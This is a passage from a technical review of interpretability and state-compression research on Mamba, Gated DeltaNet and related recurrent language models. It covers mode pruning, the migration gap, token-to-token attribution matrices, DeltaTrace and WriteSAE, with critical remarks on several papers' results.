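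### Step sizes, outputs and retrieval

The probe selects heads by their step sizes, but in Mamba-2 the step sizes contribute little to the measured effect. Making the specialist heads' step sizes independent of the input, or setting them to their median, changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing those heads' outputs raised it by 1.49 to 7.32 nats. A large step size can therefore identify a head that matters for other reasons, such as what it writes and reads.

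In Mamba-1, setting the specialists' step sizes to zero raised the loss after the opening marker by 3.02 nats at 130 million parameters and 1.71 at 2.8 billion. The intervention is much stronger in Mamba-1 because it also removes the trained offset, so these increases don't necessarily show that step sizes matter more there. With a step size of zero, the decay is 1 and the write is 0, so a channel that starts empty stays empty and has no memory. Setting the step sizes to their median is a fairer test of input dependence, and it raised the loss by only 0.30 and 0.39 nats.

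The specialists also matter for retrieval. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in about 1,000 tokens of text and counted a trial as successful if the model's average loss on the answer was below 3 nats. The largest model of each family succeeded in all 30 trials. Silencing the specialists made both models fail every trial, but silencing one random set of the same size did no harm.

A stricter comparison used other units with large step-size inputs of either sign. Silencing them left retrieval intact in Mamba-2 but reduced it to zero in Mamba-1. More than one set of units is therefore necessary for retrieval in Mamba-1 too, which makes the contrast between the architectures weaker than the first results suggest. Jiang and Zhang report the comparison of two overlapping sets only for Mamba-2, so the same test might also reveal several important sets of channels in Mamba-1.

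Mamba-2's shared step sizes may make its heads respond to several kinds of boundary. Measuring larger groups doesn't alone explain the difference from Mamba-1, since about 29% of random groups of up to 64 Mamba-1 channels were still specialists. But Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also differ in state size, among other things, so the experiment doesn't isolate the shared step size as the cause.

### Damage that any disturbance would cause

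Silencing a unit removes what it computed but also disturbs later layers, some of which may be sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia separated these effects in MambaVision-T. They replaced a block's output with its average, then shuffled the channels of that change, so that it kept exactly the same size but no longer matched what the block had computed. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the accuracy losses from the two changes differed by only 0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, an image model that uses only attention, the difference reached 8.75 points in one layer, so the method can detect a block's specific contribution.

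The content of the changes mattered more for groups of blocks. Replacing the outputs of all six Mamba blocks with their averages reduced performance by 3.90 points. Shuffled changes of the same size reduced it by 1.80 points, even when the shuffling preserved how the blocks' changes aligned with one another.

Jiang and Zhang match the sets by the number of heads silenced, but not by the size of the resulting change. Some of the damage from silencing the high-activation set could therefore reflect its larger outputs. Shuffling those outputs instead of removing them would test this. Each set contains about 250 heads, so the results for groups of blocks are probably a better guide. These results suggest that at least part of the damage depends on what the heads compute.

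In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a different kind of unit, a small group of activations that limits Mamba's performance. Their evidence is weak. In layer 20 of Mamba-130M, they classify 668 of 768 coordinates as sensitive to the step size because their activations vary strongly. They then multiply 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2. This amplifies 77% of the coordinates, so it is a poor test of whether a small group limits performance. The coordinates also can't correspond one-to-one to channels, because each layer of this model has 1,536 channels.

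The reported gains are also inconsistent. Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 23.32% for Mamba across six benchmarks, but describe 17.5% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, as the largest. In their comparison of different targets on IFEval, amplifying their chosen coordinates gives 72.5% accuracy, the same as the unmodified model, while amplifying random coordinates lowers it to 67.0%. Their choice therefore does better than a random one in this comparison, but doesn't improve on the original model.

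## Which modes trained Mamba models use

In Mamba-1, a channel's modes never interact and its output is the sum of their contributions, so one can measure the use of each mode as well as each channel. Bhattacharya used this sum to identify the modes that trained models rely on, and found that they change with the text. The audit covers Mamba-1 from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Falcon-Mamba 7B (a larger language model with the same kind of diagonal layer) and Mamba-2 at 130 and 780 million.

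### The exact cost of dropping modes

At token t, mode i of a channel contributes

m_i(t) = g_t C_i(t) h_i(t),

where g_t is the channel's output gate. Dropping a set of modes removes their contributions from the output. The squared error over a stretch of text is therefore the sum, over all pairs i and j of dropped modes, of

G_ij = Σ_t m_i(t) m_j(t).

These numbers form the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entry G_ii is the energy of mode i, the sum of its squared contributions. The other entries show whether two modes reinforce or cancel each other. For a channel with 16 modes, 136 numbers are enough to compute the exact error from dropping any of the 65,536 possible sets of modes.

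The two-mode example from the start shows why the off-diagonal entries matter. The slow mode contributed 0.5, 0.45 and 1.405 to the output, and the fast mode contributed −0.5, −0.25 and −1.125. Their energies are 2.43 and 1.58, so dropping either one alone causes a large error. Dropping both causes an error of only 2.43 + 1.58 − 3.89 = 0.12, because the two contributions nearly cancel. Someone who looked only at the energies would keep both modes.

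Bhattacharya checked the formula by removing modes from layers as they ran, in 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and number of modes. The measured errors typically differed from the predicted ones by about one part in a million. The prediction covers only the layer's own recurrent output, because later layers compute their coefficients from the altered signal.

### The migration gap

Suppose that a channel has four modes and may keep two. Their contributions don't overlap, so only the energies matter.

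| Text | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Code | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 |

If the text used to choose modes is mostly prose, a fixed set keeps modes 1 and 2. It loses an energy of 2 on prose and 13 on code, 15 in total. Choosing modes separately for each text keeps modes 1 and 3 on code, which reduces the total loss to 2 + 2 = 4. The migration gap is the ratio of the two errors, √(4/15) = 0.52. A ratio of 1 would mean the fixed set does as well as choosing for each text, and a smaller ratio means the important modes change more.

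The difference of 11 in lost energy is the energy of the mode that enters the set on code (12) minus the energy of the mode it replaces (1). Bhattacharya proves that this holds for any number of modes if one ignores cancellation between them. In the trained models, gaps calculated with and without cancellation correlate at 0.96 across layers, so extreme cases like the earlier two-mode example seem uncommon.

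Bhattacharya's audit used 96 windows of 1,024 tokens, split equally among English prose, code and technical text. Bhattacharya chose the fixed set using half of the windows and tested it on the other half. With half of the modes kept, the ratio at each model's most affected layer was 0.51 to 0.54 in Mamba-1, 0.48 in Falcon-Mamba, and 0.44 to 0.57 in Mamba-2. At these layers, a fixed set therefore produced about twice the error of a set chosen for each window.

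Most layers show a weaker effect. In Mamba-1 130M, the median ratio is 0.70 even in the band of layers where mode use shifts most, and it is close to 1 in the final layers. This band lies between about 60% and 75% of the way through the network in the smaller Mamba-1 models. In the larger ones, the layers with strong shifts are scattered, and in Mamba-2, mode use shifts at all depths. The affected Mamba-1 layers also spread their output over about five to eight modes per channel, compared with two at either end of the network.

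The sets of top modes change less than one would expect from the errors. Bhattacharya measured their overlap by comparing the top eight modes in two windows. In Mamba-1 130M, two halves of the same window typically share about 7.0 of the eight, and windows from different domains share about 6.6. Changes between domains exceeded changes within a domain in all 368 layers of the eight models, but typically by only 15% to 32%. In a pilot, the ratio was 1.28, below the threshold of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance. The gap can still be large if the few modes that enter or leave the top eight carry a lot of energy, as in the example.

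### Writes shift the modes more than decay does

Three input-dependent quantities could change which modes a layer uses: the write vector B_t, the read vector C_t and the step size Δ_t. Bhattacharya replaced each in turn with its average over the texts and recalculated the migration gap.

| Quantity held at its average | Mamba-1 130M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
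| B_t | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| C_t | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Δ_t | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The figures are medians over the affected band for Mamba-1 and over all layers for Mamba-2. Averaging the writes almost removes the gap, while averaging the step size hardly changes it. Scaling the altered layer's output back to its normal energy left the result at about 0.97, so weaker output alone doesn't explain why the gap disappears.

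Bhattacharya concludes that the writes are both necessary for the shift and largely sufficient. The evidence for sufficiency is weaker than the evidence for necessity, because when only B_t could vary, the ratio was 0.87. That is 0.13 below 1, less than half the normal shortfall of 0.30. Much of the shift seems to require writes and reads that vary together.

The structure of the layer helps explain the small effect of the step size. In Mamba-1, Δ_t multiplies the writes to all of a channel's modes equally, so it can favour one mode over another only through their different decay rates. In Mamba-2, even the decay is the same for every coordinate, so Δ_t can change the balance between modes only indirectly, by giving some tokens' writes more weight than others'. But step sizes can matter for a task without changing which modes carry the output, as they did in Kousar and Zia's copying test.

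The modes that enter and leave the top eight are mainly slow ones. Bhattacharya scored each mode by 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of contexts in which it ranks among the top eight. The score is 0 for a mode that is always or never in the top eight and 1 for a mode that is there half the time. It rises from about 0.28 for fast modes to 0.78 for the slowest tenth. A score of 0.78 corresponds to ranking in the top eight in about 27% or 73% of contexts. A slow mode accumulates writes from many tokens, so its contents depend on much more of the preceding text than a fast mode's do.

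### Why pruning scores lose their guarantees

Before selective layers existed, engineers had good methods for removing modes, but only for constant matrices. Balanced truncation ranks the directions of the state by their Hankel singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of the product of the controllability and observability Gramians. If a direction has a small value, inputs barely reach it, it barely affects the output, or both.

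The method changes to coordinates in which the two Gramians are equal and diagonal, then deletes the directions with the smallest diagonal values. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* gives the classical guarantee that the output error is at most twice the sum of the deleted values, times the size of the input. If the deleted values are 0.03 and 0.01, any input of size 1 causes an error of at most 0.08.

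The guarantee fails in a selective layer because the layer's matrices change with the input. Averaging the matrices can make a mode appear unused even when it affects the output. Suppose a mode's write and read coefficients are both 1 for half of the tokens and both −1 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so the mode has no effect in the averaged system, but deleting it from the real layer can change every output. In Mamba-1, the change of coordinates would also combine modes with different decay rates, so the transition would no longer be diagonal and the scan would be slower.

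*Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models* (Gwak, Moon and colleagues, 2024) avoids the change of coordinates by deleting whole modes from diagonal layers with constant transitions. Its method, LAST, scores each mode by its largest possible gain, which for one input and one output is |c b|/(1 − |λ|). With c b = 1, a mode with λ = 0.9 has a gain of 10 and one with λ = 0.5 has a gain of 2. LAST then rescales the scores within each layer to compare modes across layers. In layers of the S5 type, it removed a third of the modes on average, and accuracy fell by 0.52% without retraining.

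*AIRE-Prune (2026)* replaces this worst case with the total energy of a mode's response to a single input, |c b|²/(1 − |λ|²), which is 5.3 and 1.3 for the same two modes. Both scores require one value each of c, b and λ, but a Mamba mode has different values at every token, so neither score is defined for it without some kind of averaging.

Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, instead score the coordinates of Mamba-2 on sample text. Each coordinate's score is its squared state times its squared read coefficient, summed over tokens. For a single coordinate, the score equals the squared error that deleting it would cause in the output before the gate and normalization. For a set of coordinates, the summed scores omit the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix. At 1.3 billion parameters, removing half the state using this score raised perplexity from 13.17 to 14.23. Perplexity rose to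 14.56 with only the squared state and 16.16 with only the squared read coefficient, so both parts of the score help.

A GHOST score is measured on particular texts, and its accuracy on other texts depends on whether the model uses its state the same way. The migration gap tests this directly. Mamba-2's transitions all commute, so the difficulty here comes entirely from coefficients that change over time, not from mixing between directions.

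### Perplexity with half the state

Bhattacharya next measured how much the choice of modes affects prediction. The table gives perplexity on separate windows after removing half of the modes in every channel. For the LAST column, Bhattacharya removed the same total number of modes across layers instead.

| Model | Full state | Fixed set, by energy | Fixed set, by Hankel score | Fixed set, LAST-style | Set chosen from the scored window |
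|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 12.38 | 14.16 | 14.52 | 25.78 | 11.84 |
| Mamba-1 790M | 8.05 | 8.78 | 9.29 | 12.23 | 7.75 |
| Mamba-1 1.4B | 7.52 | 8.25 | 8.49 | 8.62 | 7.31 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 6.82 | 7.43 | 7.64 | 8.41 | 6.66 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 | 4.44 |

The simplest fixed ranking, by average energy, did better than the two based on systems theory. The LAST column shows results for an adaptation, which applies LAST's method of dividing the budget between layers to Hankel scores measured on sample text. Its poor results therefore aren't evidence against the original method on constant layers.

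Bhattacharya tested only one of these fixed rankings on Mamba-2, the ranking by energy. It raised perplexity from 12.30 to 13.58 at 130 million parameters and from 8.07 to 8.53 at 780 million, while sets chosen from the scored window lowered it to 11.00 and 7.33. GHOST's released code gave 13.98 and 8.77, slightly worse than ranking by energy, and these results hardly changed when it used Bhattacharya's sample texts instead of its own.

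Bhattacharya also found that this code silently removes nothing when Mamba's fast GPU routines are installed, and worked around the problem. Published comparisons of pruning methods therefore warrant some caution. Menezes and Kyrillidis report a perplexity of 13.94 for a rival gradient-based method at 1.3 billion parameters, but a team that later reran it got 539 and suspects that the original run didn't prune the model.

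In the last column of the table, half the state predicts text better than all of it because the choice of modes uses the same tokens that the model then has to predict. In Mamba-1 130M, choosing 8 of 16 modes in each of 36,864 channels could encode about 500,000 bits, while a window of text at this perplexity contains only about 3,700, so the choice can easily leak some information about those tokens. When Bhattacharya chose the modes from the first half of each window and scored the model on the second half, the advantage over the full model disappeared.

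Choosing modes from the first half of each window is a fairer test of what a usable method could achieve, and it recovered only 18% to 26% of the improvement over a fixed set. On the second halves, Mamba-1 130M had a perplexity of 12.19 with a fixed set, 11.69 with modes chosen from the first half, 10.14 with modes chosen from the scored text and 10.37 with its full state. Choosing modes from the first 256 tokens recovered 2% to 9%, depending on the model and whether a learned correction was used.

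One fixed set of modes per domain recovered only 2% to 6% of the possible improvement. Mode use does differ between prose and code, since a simple classifier could identify the domain from the mode energies with 99.7% accuracy. But it also changes within each domain over a few hundred tokens, and those changes account for most of the possible improvement.

Removing modes lowers accuracy more on tasks that depend more on earlier text. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, keeping the same half of the modes for every passage reduced the 790M model's accuracy from 63% to 41%. Choosing the modes based on each passage recovered 86% of that loss. On two question-answering tests that need little long-range memory, removing half the modes made almost no difference.

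### What counts as a mode in Mamba-2

The Mamba-2 results are for the 128 coordinates the software uses to store the state. The transition gives these coordinates no special role, so any they have must come from the SiLU activation on the writes and reads.

Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, replace the writes B_t and reads C_t with QᵀB_t and QᵀC_t after the SiLU activation, where Q is a matrix with perpendicular unit columns, and run the recurrence as before. When Q keeps all 128 directions, perplexity is exactly the same. SiLU only prevents them from building Q into the weights that produce B_t and C_t, so the compressed model needs a small extra multiplication at every token.

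They compress the state with a form of balanced truncation, using the averages of BBᵀ and CCᵀ on sample text as Gramians. The resulting directions are combinations of the stored coordinates. In the 130M model, the best 32 directions account for 96.6% of the total squared Hankel values, while the best 32 coordinates under their strongest coordinate ranking account for 70.0%. Removing half the state raised perplexity by an average of 0.8 points across five models, compared with 1.6 points for GHOST.

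The stored coordinates aren't arbitrary either. Shang and colleagues measured how well 64 coordinates can represent the 64 directions their method keeps, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and a random set of directions scores 0.55. The trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.72. SiLU may cause this partial alignment, but the measurement can't separate its effect from other influences on training. Tests that deleted a random half of the state were also inconclusive. Keeping random coordinates did less damage than keeping random directions in three models, but more in the 1.3B model, where perplexity rose by 48% with random coordinates and 31% with random directions.

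A migration gap between Mamba-2 coordinates could reflect this choice of basis, but another result from Shang and colleagues suggests that the shift is real. When they computed the directions from the text they were about to score, the degradation from removing half the state fell from 7.2% to 3.5% at 130 million parameters and from 5.1% to 1.0% at 1.3 billion. Computing them from twice as much other text brought no such improvement. The best subspace therefore also depends on the text, even when the method can choose any basis.

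Individual directions in that subspace aren't stable components of the model. The 64-dimensional subspaces obtained from different sample texts have an average overlap of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.50 for unrelated subspaces, but single directions can turn by up to 90 degrees. Many of the smaller Hankel values are nearly equal, so their directions are poorly determined, much as with equal eigenvalues. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size (2025)* avoids choosing a basis. It counts the state dimensions in use as the rank of the matrix of weights that connect all inputs before a given token to all outputs from that token on. For example, if every write so far has been along (1, 1), the rank is at most 1, even though both coordinates of the state are nonzero.

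A direction's size is also a poor guide to its usefulness. Shang and colleagues found that in a typical Mamba-2 head, a single direction holds 87% to 93% of the state's energy and nearly coincides with the layer's average write. SiLU probably contributes to this. Its outputs are rarely far below zero, so the writes share a component that accumulates. The resulting direction acts like a running average of the text and can't record which value belongs to which key. The output's energy is spread over about ten times as many directions as the state's.

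Only a few layers seem to need those weaker directions for recall. Shang and colleagues hid a five-digit number in 512 tokens of text and cut the layers of the 130M model to 8 directions each, one layer at a time. Recall fell by 67, 45 and 34 percentage points for three of the 24 layers, and by at most 5 points for each of the others. In all five models, the most sensitive layer was one of the two with the most evenly spread Hankel values.

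This damage can have little effect on perplexity. With a quarter of the total state kept, giving the three sensitive layers 64 directions each resulted in 8.3% recall and a perplexity of 29.20. Giving them 112 each, and the other layers fewer, raised recall to 52.1% but lowered perplexity only to 28.67. Pruning by a score that predicts perplexity well may therefore still remove state that the model needs for recall.

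### What eigenvalue spectra predict

Eigenvalues are easier to collect than contributions, but they show only how long a mode's contents last. *Task-Level Insights from Eigenvalues across Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) compares the eigenvalues of S4, the LRU, Mamba-2 and three kinds of attention after training on five tasks. On long-sequence tasks such as ListOps, the models that did well had many eigenvalues near 1. On recall of stored pairs and language modelling, where forgetting irrelevant tokens helps, the better models also had eigenvalues near 0. Mamba-2 had eigenvalues near both 0 and 1 and was competitive on all five tasks. S4 and the LRU rarely had eigenvalues near 0 and did worse than attention on recall and language modelling.

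Training shapes these spectra. S4's eigenvalue magnitudes were mostly between 0.5 and 1 at the start, and training moved them close to 1. The spectra also correlate with performance, but the models compared differ in many other ways. For instance, adding a short convolution or an output gate also changed the eigenvalues, apparently because the added component took over part of the recurrence's function.

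The eigenvalues for attention are harder to interpret because they depend on how the recurrence is written. Rickenbach and colleagues write attention as a recurrence whose transition is the previous normalizer divided by the current one, so if the normalizer doubles at some token, the eigenvalue is 0.5. If the normalizer were instead applied when reading from the state, the eigenvalue would be 1 at every token and the outputs would be exactly the same. Values above 1, which Rickenbach and colleagues describe as a possible source of instability, may also result from this choice.

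One of their experiments agrees with Bhattacharya's finding about writes. They fixed the step size in Mamba-2's decay but let the writes vary. On ListOps, this version performed much like S4, and all its eigenvalues were close to 1. Input-dependent decay is evidently not essential for ListOps, though this is an easy case because the task requires little forgetting.

In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the spectrum to explain why Mamba models fail on texts much longer than those in training. They plot e^{−a} for the trained decay rates a of Mamba-2 1.3B and find values near both 0 and 1 in every layer. The plotted values leave out the step size, which also affects the decay that the model applies. A head with a = 5 has a plotted value of 0.007, but with a step size of 0.01 it keeps 95% of its state at each token.

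For constant decays and random inputs, they prove that the expected size of the state grows without limit as the decays approach 1. To correct this, they propose rescaling the rates a, whereas an earlier method, MambaExtend, rescales the step sizes Δ. Both changes have the same effect on the decay e^{−Δa}, but the step size also multiplies the writes. Under a constant input of 1, a head with Δ = 0.1 and a = 0.1 settles at a state of about 10. Doubling a halves that to about 5, while doubling Δ leaves it at about 10, because the stronger writes offset the faster decay. If the state has grown too large, rescaling the rates is therefore the more direct remedy.

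Rescaling the rates worked better than rescaling the step sizes in Mamba-2, but the results were mixed in Mamba-1. Lu and colleagues fitted one scaling factor per layer on 20 sample texts and measured perplexity on books. At 64,000 tokens, Mamba-2 1.3B had a perplexity of 1,479 without changes, 27.5 with rescaled step sizes and 4.7 with rescaled rates. In Mamba-1 1.4B, rescaling the step sizes gave a lower perplexity than rescaling the rates at 32,000 tokens (5.3 against 14.9), but a much higher one at 64,000 (1,648 against 19.1).

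The comparison with the unmodified models is less reliable. Even at 2,000 tokens, about the length used in training, fitting 48 factors appears to reduce the perplexity of Mamba-2 1.3B from 9.52 to 4.38. This gain is implausibly large for so few numbers, which suggests that something else differed between the two measurements.

State size also can't be the whole explanation. In Mamba-2 1.3B, the largest state norm on books rises from 161 at 2,000 tokens to 1,241 at 16,000, as the theory suggests. From 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the norm stays almost constant, ending at 1,243, while perplexity rises from 116 to 1,479.

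## Tracing tokens and writes instead of modes

Bhattacharya could measure how much Mamba uses each mode because its modes are the same for every input. The heads of RWKV-7 and the delta-rule models have no modes that stay the same across inputs. But their updates are still linear in the state once the input has set the coefficients, so one can instead calculate how much of a single write reaches the output at each later token.

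### The token-to-token matrix

The weights that link each write to each later read form a token-to-token matrix M with the entries

M(t, s) = C_t Φ(t, s) B_s.

Each entry of M is the product of the read at t, the transitions between s and t, and the write at s. Entries with s later than t are zero. Like the layer's output, M doesn't depend on the choice of basis.

In a DeltaNet head, the read is the query q_t, the write is β_s k_s, and M(t, s) is the weight on the value v_s. The table shows three tokens passing through a head that has two key coordinates and one value column, with β = 1 for every token.

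| Token | Key | Query | Value | Weight on value 1 | Weight on value 2 | Weight on value 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 2 | −0.48 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 7 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0 | 4.4 |

The first token writes along (1, 0). The second token's erase turns this direction into (0.64, −0.48), and its query reads the second coordinate, which gives −0.48. The third token's erase removes the second coordinate and leaves (0.64, 0), so its query reads 0.64. The output at token 3 is 0.64 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which matches the result of applying the delta rule step by step. The calculation works even though these three transitions have no common basis.

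Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) introduced this matrix in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* to interpret Mamba. They call it hidden attention because an attention layer also multiplies its values by a matrix it computes from the input. The weights in each row of an attention matrix are positive and sum to 1, whereas M can have negative entries and its rows can have any sum.

Mamba also produces far more matrices than an attention model. Each channel has its own matrix, which is a sum of one matrix per mode. The small image model that Ali and colleagues use as an example has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable attention model has 3 heads. To get one matrix per layer, Ali and colleagues average over the channels, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. They then add the identity matrix to account for the skip connection, and multiply the resulting matrices of all layers together.

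Ali and colleagues tested these maps mainly on image classifiers, by blacking out pixels in order of relevance and measuring the average accuracy. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, a good map should make accuracy fall quickly. The average was 18.8% for Mamba and 20.6% for an attention model. When the least relevant pixels are removed first, accuracy should stay high, and the averages were 41.9% and 43.5%. Mamba's accuracy was lower in both orders, so its maps scored better on the first test and worse on the second. As they note, Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches. When the maps were used to outline the main object, they classified 71.0% of pixels correctly for Mamba and 66.8% for the attention model.

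For language, "The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models" compares maps from Mamba-130M with maps from Pythia-160M, an attention model, and finds them similar. It plots rescaled absolute values for Mamba, so the comparison hides the signs and sizes of the weights, the properties in which the two kinds of matrix differ most.

### Including the rest of the block

A Mamba block also contains a convolution, a SiLU activation and an output gate. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include all of these in one matrix. A convolution is already a matrix, and a gate is a diagonal matrix for a given input. SiLU(x) is x times a sigmoid of x, so they treat the sigmoid as another coefficient. The normalization in Mamba-2 becomes a diagonal matrix in the same way. They derive similar matrices for RWKV and for Griffin, a model built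 on the RG-LRU.

The convolution adds up contributions from several neighbouring tokens, and SiLU then acts on the sum. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) instead applies SiLU to each token's contribution separately. Suppose two tokens contribute 2 and −1. The true result is SiLU(1) = 0.73, but LaTIM assigns 1.76 to the first token and −0.27 to the second, which add up to 1.49. Wolf and colleagues would multiply both contributions by the sigmoid of 1 and assign 1.46 and −0.73, which add up to the correct 0.73. However, that sigmoid depends on both tokens, so their method doesn't fully separate the tokens either.

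LaTIM then follows each token's contribution through the gate and the output projection. This gives one vector for each pair of tokens, covering all channels, and the vector's length is the importance score. This avoids averaging weights with opposite signs across channels.

Pitorro and Treviso first tested LaTIM on models with 13 million parameters, which they trained to copy a string of 50 tokens. A correct map should link each copied token to its source or a close neighbour. LaTIM's average precision, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for Mamba-2, compared with 0.49 for the hidden-attention matrix. For Mamba-1 the difference was much smaller, 0.41 against 0.36.

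They also fine-tuned Mamba models to translate and compared the maps with word alignments. On one set of German–English sentences, the alignment error for the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 was 0.46 with LaTIM, 0.84 with hidden attention and 0.50 with MambaLRP, which propagates relevance backward through the network. The LaTIM and hidden attention figures are for each method's best layer, while MambaLRP combines all layers. When LaTIM also combined layers, its error was 0.68, so its advantage over MambaLRP depends on choosing a good layer.

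These tests check whether a map matches the links people expect. A model could translate a word correctly by relying on other words, and an accurate map would then receive a poor score. Maps can be more informative when the model makes a mistake. Given a text with several keys, each paired with a number, a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 returned the wrong number for one key. LaTIM's map showed that the model hadn't focused consistently on the right key.

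LaTIM's approximation gets worse with depth. In Mamba-2 370M, the error averaged 0.21 over the first third of the layers and 0.57 over the last third. Pitorro and Treviso therefore removed the activation and continued training, which reduced the error to exactly zero. Translation quality hardly changed, going from 83.4 to 83.3 on a standard scale.

All these matrices describe one text, because the coefficients depend on the input.

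### Passing credit through the gates

In the DeltaNet example, the second token's erase reduces the weight on the first value from 1 to 0.64. In the matrix, the second token's contribution includes its own value but not this reduction, because the matrix treats the transitions as constants, as frozen-coefficient analysis does.

Liang and colleagues designed DeltaTrace to include such effects. The user chooses some tokens in a prompt, and the model scores a fixed response twice, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-sequence marker in place of each chosen token. DeltaTrace takes the difference between the two log-probabilities and works backward, dividing it among the inputs of each operation until it reaches the chosen tokens.

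For an operation with one input, it replaces the derivative with the slope of the straight line between the two runs. The decay 1/(1 + e^x) in the earlier example has a slope of −0.231 between x = 0 and x = 1, while its derivative is −0.25 at x = 0 and −0.197 at x = 1.

When two inputs to a product both change, the method also needs a rule for dividing the resulting change between them. Suppose a gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the state it multiplies rises from 2 to 4, so the product rises from 1 to 3.6. If the gate changes first, it accounts for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of the increase and the state for 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the state changes first, the gate accounts for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the state for 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. DeltaTrace averages the shares from the two orders, assigning 1.2 to the gate and 1.4 to the state.

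In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the method does both calculations for the whole sequence of states and averages the results. It then assigns credit to the values, keys, queries, decay and erase strength at every token, so a token that only caused the layer to forget something can receive a score. Scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured difference.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, and compared it with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with the marker in 20 steps and measured how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of 13 tasks. In a test of 48 questions that require combining facts, the sentences DeltaTrace ranked in the top 30% of the passage contained all the supporting facts for 95.8% of questions, compared with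 58.3% for FlashTrace.

This deletion test somewhat favours DeltaTrace because the test uses the same marker as DeltaTrace's reference run. A different reference, or a different rule for dividing the effect of a product among its factors, would give different scores. The results cover the whole hybrid model, so they don't show how accurate the scores are for the recurrent layers alone. Each explanation applies to one prompt, one response and one choice of masked tokens.

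### Learning a dictionary of writes

Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to find patterns that recur across texts. This small network learns a dictionary of patterns, called atoms, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trains such networks on recurrent states. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each Gated DeltaNet head has a 128-by-128 state, so an unrestricted atom would contain 16,384 numbers. Every write to this state is a rank-one matrix β k vᵀ, a column times a row. Young gave the atoms the same form, p rᵀ, where p acts as a key and r as a value. Each atom then needs only 256 numbers and can replace one of the model's own writes.

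In the main test, Young removes the model's write at a token where an atom is active, inserts the atom at the strength the autoencoder assigned to it, and lets the model continue. The table shows how far this moves the model's final predictions, measured as a median KL divergence, where 0 means no change. The first three rows are for one head in each of three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

| Layer | Atom inserted | Write deleted | Random atom inserted | Atom better than deletion |
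|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Gated DeltaNet, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

The atom did better than deleting the write at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions in Gated DeltaNet. This result is consistent, but doing better than deletion is a weak test. In layers 1 and 17, the median change with the atom is still more than 70% of the change from deletion.

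These effect sizes are also hard to reconcile with another of Young's results. Deleting a single write in layer 9 changed the predictions by a median of 1.09, yet deleting every write where one of the closely matching atoms was active raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token.

The rank-one form brought no advantage in Gated DeltaNet. Young also trained an autoencoder with unrestricted atoms, then replaced each atom with its closest rank-one matrix. The replacements beat deletion at 91.4% of positions in layer 9, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. In RWKV-7, both methods did worse than deletion at more than half the positions.

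The atoms resemble the model's own writes most closely in Gated DeltaNet and least in Mamba-2. Young attributes this to the form of the write, which *WriteSAE* describes as diagonal in Mamba-2. But only Mamba-2's transition is diagonal. Its write, Δ_t B_t x_tᵀ, is a rank-one matrix like Gated DeltaNet's, so the rank of the write can't explain the difference.

### A formula for the effect of a write

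Young also derives a formula for how an added atom changes the score, or logit, that the model gives to a possible next token. Suppose someone adds a small multiple ε of p rᵀ to a Gated DeltaNet state. The layer's later keys, values and gates stay the same, so its later writes cancel when one subtracts the original run from the altered one. One further token then turns the added part p rᵀ into

α (p − β(k·p)k) rᵀ.

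The value part r doesn't change, because the columns of the state never mix. The key part p keeps its direction if k·p is close to zero, meaning that the new key barely overlaps the atom. The erase then has almost nothing to remove, and the token only multiplies the added part by its decay α. After many such tokens, the added part is ε G p rᵀ, where G is the product of the decays. A query q_t reads ε G (p·q_t) r from it. If u is the direction of the head's output that raises the score of a particular token, that score changes by about

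ε G (p·q_t)(r·u).

With β = 1 and p = (1, 0), a later key of (0.1, 0.995) changes p to (0.99, −0.10), close to the original. The key (0.6, 0.8) from the three-token example changes it to (0.64, −0.48), so the formula fails. Small overlaps can also add up. If β is 1 and later keys point in random directions in a 128-dimensional space, each leaves on average 127/128 of the component along p. About 92% of that component remains after ten tokens, but only 46% after a hundred, not counting the decay.

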